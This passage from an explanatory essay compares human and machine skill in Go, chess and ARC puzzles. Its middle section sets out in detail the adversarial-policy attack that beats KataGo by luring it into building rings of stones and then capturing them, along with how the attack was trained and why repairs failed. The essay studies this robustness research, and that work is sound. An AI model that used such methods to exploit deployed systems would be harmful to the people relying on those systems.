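Professionals also became more willing to try new moves. In each game, the researchers identified the novel move, the first one that produced a sequence nobody had played before. After 2016 this move began to come earlier in the game, even though it should come later as the record of past games grows. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

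These gains look small, but they can add up over a game. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who practises with AI, argues from the same data that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. But each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves. Against an opponent who had not improved, an extra 0.6 points on each would add up to about 18 points, raising the chance of winning an even game from 50% to 68%. This estimate comes from KataGo and assumes that both sides play the rest of the game about as well as KataGo does. People make bigger mistakes later on, so the same advantage would probably decide fewer games between them.

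Shin and colleagues found evidence that professionals did more than memorise the program's moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games differed from every earlier game by move 21. It rose too for replies made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line. The rise in the novelty of professionals' moves hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that moves copied from those games would not count as new.

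The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw a Go program, so something else may have contributed. Still, after 66 years with little change, the timing makes AI by far the most likely cause. A harder problem is that the study uses KataGo to judge moves, so people score higher when they play as it does. That would be a serious objection in essay writing, but it is a smaller one in Go because KataGo's choice of moves has been tested in games it could have lost.

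### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals learned by studying the moves that programs played. Schut and colleagues worked with AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. They instead looked for ideas inside its network and tried to teach them to chess grandmasters.

When AlphaZero considers a position, its search finds a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Each position along these lines produces a list of numbers inside the network, z. The researchers searched for another list, v, with few entries other than zero, for which

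v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(inferior)

at each step they compared. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Such a list measures something that the preferred line has more of, perhaps active pieces or space, even if chess players have no name for it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed, in order to find ideas that it had learned late in training.

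This produced many candidates, some of which were already familiar or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each idea could be taught to another network. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the idea. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

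To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from human games. They kept an idea only if they could reconstruct its list v more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas. About 175 of every 10,000 candidates would survive both stages. An idea that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a human player may still have thought of it before.

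In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, to attack a knight and provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness like this, but the reason here was unusual. With Black's pawn on its new square, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved.

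The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are anonymous.

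| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Their results improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. But when results vary this much between ideas, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than the reported error suggests.

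The experiment also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, so the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think players at this level already look for non-obvious moves. The second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. The experiment makes it plausible that grandmasters can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it is too small to show how many.

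### How foreign the strategies were

These cases seem to be strong evidence for the generality view, since machines found strategies that no person was using and that were good enough for people to copy. But people could copy only the strategies they were able to learn, and those may already have been fairly close to human play.

The shoulder hit was a standard technique before AlphaGo used it on an unusual line. People would also occasionally play a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If every position in Shin and colleagues' data had offered one move that unlikely, professionals would have played about 580 of them. AlphaZero's play has human elements too. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) could read many human chess concepts from its network, though nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person.

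Schut and colleagues had also discarded nearly everything that they couldn't teach to another network. Even so, the grandmasters missed more than half of the final puzzles. For example, they did not seem to learn to build up space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before the teaching. Afterwards, he rejected its move in another such puzzle because he saw a reply that would let Black keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's evaluation, that reply left Black's rook badly placed. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to material and to the king's safety than AlphaZero does. They also note that AlphaZero can play moves that require more calculation, and teaching can't give people that capacity.

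Go professionals have not caught up with the programs either. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start in every game. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. He had five hours for his moves, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Many people in the Go world had still expected him to lose.

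The part of a program's play that people can't learn is still skill, because it wins games. Otherwise AlphaGo's skill in March 2016 would depend on how well professionals studied it afterwards. If a person can take an idea from a program and use it well in new positions, though, the idea probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of that program. People who understand an idea can also say when it should fail, as with a queen sacrifice that works only if Black's pawn has moved.

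People can judge the strategies they don't understand only by the program's results, much as they do with a computer-checked proof that nobody can follow. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that strong players try to avoid fighting KataGo because they assume, when it starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, that it has already worked out an answer. KataGo's record makes that assumption sensible, but the record comes mostly from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go. Other opponents have found positions in which such programs have no answer.

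## The attack that beats superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players, but it loses to people who have barely learned Go. The program beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. In a typical game, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone who has played for a few months might find.

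### Liberties, groups and rings

Go players place stones on the points where the lines cross. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties, so a stone in the middle of the board starts with four. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. Two touching stones in the middle have six. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

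A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone in either one would have no liberties. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins. Beginners therefore learn to count liberties.

Wang and colleagues describe one game move by move, with KataGo playing Black. Its opponent, called the adversary, opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary started a small group that any experienced player would consider dead, meaning unable to avoid capture. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the black stones around this group. Over more than 100 moves, those black stones joined into a closed ring, with white stones both inside and outside.

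Until move 189, KataGo could have rescued the ring and won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere, and after that move nothing could save the ring. In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

### How the researchers found the attack

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The adversary started as a random network and trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would get better at beating KataGo rather than imitating it. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network on the position. It could do this for any position, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network.

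A random network would lose every game against a champion and learn little. The researchers therefore trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo first, and moved on to a stronger one each time the adversary was winning often enough.

The first weakness the researchers found had more to do with how games end than with Go strategy. A game ends when both players pass, and an early adversary got KataGo to pass while it was behind under the computer scoring rules it was trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass too early and trained a new adversary, which learned the ring attack. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

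KataGo loses to the attack less often when it searches more, but it still loses most games. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The 97.3% figure is for 4,096 visits. With a million visits KataGo lost 82% of 50 games, and with ten million it lost 72% of 50, although a search that long takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

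The adversary otherwise plays poorly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The attack works on other programs too. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These are low rates, but the best human players almost never beat either program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on the same server. He also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human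 or machine.

### Average strength and exploitability

Go and chess rating systems give each player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. On the usual scale, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would make it far stronger, by about 620 points. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so one number per player can't account for all these results.

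A rating summarises average strength, which is how well a player does against a typical range of opponents. Exploitability measures something else, namely how far a strategy's result against its worst opponent falls below the best value that any player can guarantee. If u(s, t) is the average result of strategy s against opponent t, and v is the best guaranteed value, then

exploitability of s = v − (the lowest u(s, t) over all opponents t)

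In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, choosing at random guarantees an average of 0. Always playing rock scores −1 against paper, so it has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. But its average strength can still be excellent. If nine in ten opponents always play scissors and the rest always play paper, it averages 0.8 a game.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees an average score of at least 0.5. KataGo at 4,096 visits scored 0.027 against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5. The true figure may be higher, because another opponent might do better.

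A perfect player would presumably beat KataGo and every professional almost every time, so high exploitability isn't damning in itself. The adversary's result is remarkable because such a weak player achieved it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines three measures of robustness. The first is how much computing it takes to train an opponent that beats the program. The second is how fast the program's win rate against an opponent rises as the program searches further. The third is whether the program is "human-robust". A program isn't human-robust if an observer who knows everything about the game could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who would, without hindsight, consistently and deliberately do much better. None of the Go programs tested met this standard. An amateur can defeat the ring attacks in the study by capturing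 the small group inside the ring first.

An ordinary test of playing strength would almost certainly miss the problem. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimates that large rings in any danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary games would therefore have at least a 37% chance of including none, and one or two losses would hardly change the score.

KataGo's games against people also show the gap between its average and worst results. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin Jin-seo needed his two-stone head start in 2026 because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. A few years earlier, Pelrine gave a KataGo program nine stones and won. That program used an older network, from before KataGo's training included the attack, but it was already too strong for professionals.

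### Why a ring is hard to count

Wu gave his explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a blog post about the attack. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional. Such a network processes the board in many layers, and in each layer a point receives information mostly from its immediate neighbours. To count a long group's liberties, the network has to pass a running total from stone to stone.

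This works if the group is a line or has branches. In a line of stones with seven liberties, the total grows along the line and stops at seven at the far end. If the two ends are joined, however, the same liberties can be counted again on each lap, giving 14 after two laps and 21 after three. A ring with seven liberties may then seem to have far too many to be in danger.

The network could avoid this by tracking which liberties it had already counted, but that takes a more complicated method. Wu suggests that training put little pressure on the network to learn one, since the simple method works in more than 99.9% of cases. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are common in games and the network can process the whole shape within a few layers.

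The blog post had expressed doubt that rings could fully explain KataGo's misjudgements, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, since KataGo solves those problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept its other important features, KataGo usually stopped misjudging it.

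In a similar test, Wang and colleagues broke the ring in one position by changing the colour of a single stone. This altered the score by at most one point and left the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. They also found a few parts of the network's 26th layer that responded strongly to the change. These parts differed most in a later version of KataGo trained to resist the attack. This is good evidence that the ring is what matters, but it doesn't establish that the network counts liberties twice. Wu himself was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

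Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution was responsible for the vulnerability. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which any point can exchange information directly with any other. With 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of its three games against professionals. The team's project page, *Vision transformer*, describes it as "just shy of superhuman". An adversary trained against the program still won 78% of games when the program had 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the program at 512 visits.

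Convolution therefore can't be the only cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would cope. The other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in self-play for a program to learn about them, could still be right. A program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that repeatedly sets up the positions it handles worst.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

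Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. Five months later, the original adversary won none of its 400 games against KataGo at 600 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later versions of KataGo. They also tried a more thorough defence of their own. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The table gives the results for the ring attacks. Each program faced an adversary trained specifically to beat it, so the rising figures for KataGo don't mean it was getting worse.

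| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

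The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on ring positions for well over a year, including some from Tseng and colleagues' own earlier attacks. The adversary that won 56% of games against it at 65,536 visits took only 9% as much computing to train as KataGo did.

The nine rounds of training made KataGo more resistant to adversaries it had already played, but weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the retrained version when both had 4,096 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the retrained version, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The training therefore made some attacks much harder but did not remove the weakness.

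In *Beyond the board*, a discussion of these results, Wu explained why the repairs don't carry over from one ring to the next. The ring may be large or small, and may have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may also be racing against another group outside. These features combine into a huge number of fights. An adversary only has to find one that KataGo handles badly, and training KataGo on that one does little to improve its play in the others. People find the differences minor and can defend against all of these attacks about equally well.

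Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In their "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then needs to capture one back but can't, because the rules forbid recreating an earlier board position. As a result, a group of the adversary's that had seemed dead survives. The attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed which version of the repetition rule was in force. The rule almost never affects the right move, so training did little to teach the network when it does.

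KataGo itself switched to a transformer design in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These are improvements in average strength, but nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against an adversary trained to beat them. The earlier transformer program is a reason not to assume that they are safe.

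### A missing concept or a rare gap

One interpretation is that KataGo never learned what a liberty is, but learned something that agrees with the real concept in nearly every position that comes up in normal play. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* points out that Go has few basic concepts and that much of a learner's progress comes from getting better at recognising them on the board. A program this strong had seemed certain to have mastered them. The failed repairs support this interpretation, because a person who understood liberties would count them the same way on a ring as on a line and wouldn't need a new lesson for each kind of ring.

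One could also see the failure as a small gap in a very large skill. Ordinary races between groups come in many varieties too, and some are hard even for lifelong professionals. KataGo usually handles these well because its practice games contain plenty of them. Search can also make up for part of what the network lacks. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight of them. But these positions came from games against an earlier adversary, and the finished one sets traps that take longer to spring.

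The better description depends on the ability in question. KataGo's record is ample evidence that it beats people who are trying to play good Go, and a flaw that matters in fewer than one game in 1,000 hardly affects that claim. But the record is poor evidence that KataGo can tell whether a group is safe, because it often can't in a recognisable class of positions, all reachable by legal moves. For that ability its method is a shortcut, even though KataGo also plays moves as good as AlphaGo's move 37.

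KataGo's failure fits the generality view better than the human-likeness view, because the problem is that its method fails on rings, not that the method is unlike a human one. As one commenter on the blog post noted, programmers make a similar mistake when they write a routine to explore a network of connected points and forget to record which points it has visited. The routine works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Adding the record would fix the error without making the routine any more like a person looking at a board. Still, those who hold the human-likeness view can fairly say that their caution would have helped here. We can safely assume that a person who beats champions can count liberties, and many people assumed the same of KataGo.

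The attack is a problem for the outcome view only if the view's defenders are careless about which outcomes they count. A claim about KataGo's skill against all opponents has to include its losses to a novice-level program. A claim based on KataGo's wins should specify the opponents, just as a claim that an image feature is robust should specify the permitted changes to the picture.

### Whether people have such gaps

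The blog post's title claims that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the best ones. A commenter objected that a program had found the winning strategy, using a large amount of computing, and that people had merely carried it out. The reply was that chess players also prepare with computers, and someone who used one to find a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's favourite openings, and then beat him with it, would still have won the game. Nobody can memorise a reply to every move, so a player has to learn a general idea and work out how to apply it. Pelrine did this when he adapted the attack to different opponents and head starts.

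This is a good argument that Pelrine's wins are his own, but it doesn't justify the title. "Superhuman" usually refers to average strength, and by that measure KataGo has been superhuman for years. The title would be right if the word meant that no person could ever win. Tseng and colleagues avoid this dispute by calling the stronger property "human-robustness".

Their standard is demanding because it compares a program at its worst with an ordinary person playing normally. Professionals might fail it too, since they occasionally make blunders that an amateur would have avoided. But nobody knows how to cause those blunders in nine games out of ten, as the attack does with the program.

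Human players may have similar weaknesses that nobody has looked hard enough to find. The adversary trained against a copy of KataGo that never got tired or learned from its defeats, and it could check how that copy would respond to any position. Nobody has been able to train against a human player in this way. One participant in the discussion suggested that, with unlimited access to a simulation of Carlsen, the same kind of training might find a way to beat him. The reply was that it would surely find flaws, but probably ones that only another top grandmaster could exploit.

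That guess seems reasonable for a gap as crude as KataGo's. Professionals study one another's games for weaknesses and have strong incentives to find them, so someone would probably have noticed if a champion regularly overlooked a group that a beginner could save. Subtler gaps are harder to rule out, since people fall for optical illusions and some altered pictures.

People can also defend themselves by learning during a match, which KataGo cannot do. A professional who lost a large ring in the first game would watch for rings in the second, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until its developers retrain it. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that update themselves while an opponent is still searching for a weakness, but they did not test one.

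## Grid puzzles designed around human concepts

KataGo played millions of practice games without learning to count the liberties of a large ring. The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a test on which that kind of practice would help little. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule. He built the puzzles around concepts that people share, so the test depends on a human standard however a model solves it.

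### What an ARC puzzle measures

Each puzzle starts with a few demonstrations, pairs of coloured grids showing the same change before and after. The test-taker then gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after" grid. In one puzzle, the change is to cut out the part of the grid inside the largest rectangle. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right.

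The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes knowing that objects hold together and persist, that one small group can be larger than another, and that one shape can lie inside another. Chollet treats this knowledge as close to innate. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that its innateness is controversial, though people clearly have these concepts.

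Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. A slow learner can become skilled with enough practice, so a fair comparison requires people and machines to start with similar knowledge. People can't set aside what they know about objects, so Chollet made that knowledge the common starting point.

The correct answers in ARC also depend on human concepts. The rules of Go determine who has won, but any set of ARC demonstrations fits many rules, and these can give different outputs for the test grid. The correct output is the one that follows from the rule people find simplest. Even someone who cares only about outcomes therefore needs a human standard to judge which outcome is correct.

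Chollet argued that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", where fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This construct is partly defined by process, because it includes reasoning with a particular set of concepts, but it doesn't require any particular steps. Chollet's framework treats how a system learns as a black box, and ARC scores only the final grid. A system could therefore get full marks using quite different concepts. Chollet listed among ARC's weaknesses that its validity had not been established.

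The early programs that did best on ARC worked nothing like people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a different set of 100 puzzles. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. The scores do not show which concepts o3 used.

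### Right grids from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, investigated this with ConceptARC, a simpler collection of puzzles covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks. They tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since overtaken all three. They asked each model for the finished grid and a written rule explaining the change.

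The models usually received the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a color. In this format and without tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People in an earlier study got 73% right.

The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but misses that concept. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. For this comparison, the models could also write and run Python programs, but o3's accuracy stayed about the same, at 75.6%. About 27% of the correct grids from both o3 and Gemini came with unintended or incorrect rules, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

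Some unintended rules treated the colour codes as quantities. The table gives a simplified version of one ConceptARC puzzle, in which all the shapes are the same size.

| Grid | Shapes from top to bottom | Shapes left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | blue (1), green (3), cyan (8), red (2) | green, cyan |
| Demonstration 2 | green (3), orange (7), grey (5), blue (1) | orange, grey |
| Test | cyan (8), red (2), yellow (4), blue (1) | ? |

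A person would probably say that the top and bottom shapes disappear, leaving red and yellow in the test grid. Both demonstrations also fit the rule that the two shapes with the lowest colour numbers disappear, but that rule leaves cyan and yellow. Someone looking at coloured shapes could hardly think of the second rule, because blue doesn't look lower than cyan.

For the real puzzle, Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but produced the wrong test grid. In the same set-up, Claude gave the intended rule, while o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit the demonstrations.

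Rules based on colour numbers often fit a puzzle's demonstrations by coincidence. Suppose a puzzle has two demonstrations, each with two colours, one of which has to change. If the numbers are arbitrary, there is a 50% chance that the colour that changes has the higher number both times or the lower number both times. In one "above and below" puzzle, the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations, and o3 based its rule on that.

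### How often each kind of rule failed

An unintended rule could still be good if it kept giving right answers. Beger and colleagues publish percentages that can be used to calculate how often each kind of rule came with a wrong test grid. The table covers the runs that used digits and Python.

| Model | Wrong grids with intended rules | Wrong grids with unintended rules | Wrong grids with incorrect rules |
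|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 275 (4%) | 61 of 137 (45%) | 42 of 65 (65%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 221 (5%) | 48 of 105 (46%) | 124 of 147 (84%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64 of 276 (23%) | 45 of 70 (64%) | 78 of 102 (76%) |

The unintended rules fitted every demonstration, but about half of them failed on the next grid. Carelessness explains little of this for o3, since its grid matched its stated rule in 98.1% of the cases the researchers could check. Claude's figures are higher partly because about 20 of its correct grids were marked wrong for their format.

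These figures are weaker evidence for human concepts than they seem, because the designers used the intended rule to decide which grid was right, so anyone who applies that rule correctly must get the right answer. Harder puzzles may also lead models both to use unintended rules and to produce wrong grids. The figures do show that a model's unintended rule often disagreed with the human one when applied to a new grid. On ConceptARC, that makes the unintended rule a shortcut, because the construct covers exactly the cases to which people would extend the concept.

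Unintended rules can also give correct answers on several tests. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose visible cells filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. That rule worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on all three test grids, but it would fail on a similar puzzle in which another shape filled a smaller share.

Other rules in this class look much more general. For a puzzle in the "inside and outside" group, Gemini checked whether the black cells next to a magenta cell were connected to the edge of the grid. This is a sound way to find what lies outside a closed shape, and programmers often use it. But Gemini's rule considered cells one at a time, so it would leave behind the middle of a magenta square three cells wide. For a puzzle that required extracting one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 gave a five-step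 procedure for finding the shortest block that recreates the whole when repeated. This is close to a definition of "one copy of a repeating pattern", though Beger and colleagues think it bears no relation to the intended concept.

Beger and colleagues say they don't consider unintended rules incorrect, only different from the rules the designers had in mind. Their classification therefore suits the human-likeness view better than the generality view. It puts the colour-number rule in the same class as o3's search for a repeating block, although the first depends on a coincidence and the second might work on any repeating pattern. Someone who holds the generality view would want to test each rule on new variations of its puzzle before deciding which were shortcuts.

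### How fair the comparison with people is

The difference between o3's 27% and people's 7% is less certain than it seems, because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify the rules people gave for about 19% of their correct grids. These rules were missing or unclear. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the human figure would have been about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since a vague or missing answer doesn't suggest that the person used such a rule. If the unclassified rules were like the others, the human figure would be about 9%. The earlier study collected no rules from people who got a grid wrong, so it is unknown how often people's unintended rules fail.

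People seem to use the intended concepts. For 476 of the 480 tasks, at least one person gave the intended rule along with a correct grid.

People saw pictures, whereas the models received rows of digits. People given the digits might also notice patterns in the numbers, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues answer that they are disputing a claim other researchers based on scores on the same digits, that models reason with human-like abstractions. This is a fair response to that claim, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from the solver and how much from the format. The format probably also affected the wording of the rules. People mentioned shapes and objects more often, while the models, which received rows of numbers, mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often.

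Giving o3 pictures didn't make its rules more like people's. About 30% of its correct grids still came with unintended or incorrect rules. But it solved far fewer puzzles from pictures, and it often used image-processing programs to help read them, so this comparison is also imperfect.

A stated rule is also only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. The close match between rules and grids makes it less likely that the rules were irrelevant, but a model could produce a grid by one method and then find a rule that describes it. Mitchell, who took part in the study, calls stated rules a first approximation to an explanation.

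The rules also varied between runs. The researchers gave each model 48 of the tasks three times, with digits and without tools. A model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the tasks, although its overall percentages stayed steady. One answer is therefore not enough to show that o3 always solves a given puzzle by colour numbers. People also switch strategies on spatial tests, but usually between items.

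o3 and people also had different strengths, despite similar total scores. On counting puzzles, o3 with Python got 80% right and people 61%. On puzzles that involve cleaning up stray cells, o3 got 47% and people 89%. A person with o3's overall score would probably have a different pattern of mistakes, which matters when using human results to predict o3's performance.

### When a model knows the rule but gets the grid wrong

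With pictures, the score instead made o3 look less capable than its rules did. Using Python, it gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Its grid was wrong in 94 of the 192 cases where it gave the intended rule, compared with 11 of 275 such cases with digits.

The difference was even larger without Python, when o3 got only 27 of the 480 grids right (5.6%) but gave the intended rule for 146 (30%). The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put shapes slightly out of place, or mixed up the colours. These are failures of performance, and they are weak evidence about a model's competence in abstract reasoning, such as whether it understands "above" or "inside".

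When the grids were shown as pictures instead of digits, o3's accuracy with Python fell from 75.6% to 29.2%, while the share of its rules that were the intended ones fell only from 57% to 40%. The smaller drop in intended rules suggests that the change affected o3's reasoning less than its ability to read and reproduce the grids, and that grid accuracy alone exaggerates how much worse it reasons about pictures.

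### Puzzles with different symbols

If a model uses the digits only as names for colours, replacing them with other symbols should make no difference. Beger and colleagues tried this with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the public puzzles of the original ARC and of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025. They replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark, and so on, and ran each test twice.

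| Puzzles | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Original ARC | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

When the puzzles were presented in a format other than digits, accuracy dropped by about 14 percentage points on the original puzzles and 8 on the harder ones. The intended rules were the same in both formats, so part of the score with digits depended on something other than those rules. Mitchell and a colleague had seen a similar drop when they gave earlier models letter puzzles with an altered alphabet.

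The researchers call this test preliminary, and it doesn't show why the score fell. GPT-5.2 may have used the order of the digits, as Gemini did in the puzzle about removing shapes. It may have been more familiar with ARC in its usual format. Punctuation marks may also be harder for a language model to read as a grid. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would help separate these explanations. Without the digits, GPT-5.2 still achieved about four-fifths of its score on the original puzzles, so most of its success didn't depend on them.

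There is independent evidence that models know ARC's usual format. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while working on a puzzle. These are ARC's colour codes, but the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that the tests no longer required them to adapt much to anything new.

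### Scoring by the number of moves

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", so that players would need only core knowledge. They kept 110 of the games private and made them unlike the public ones.

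The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether they finish. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, then

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

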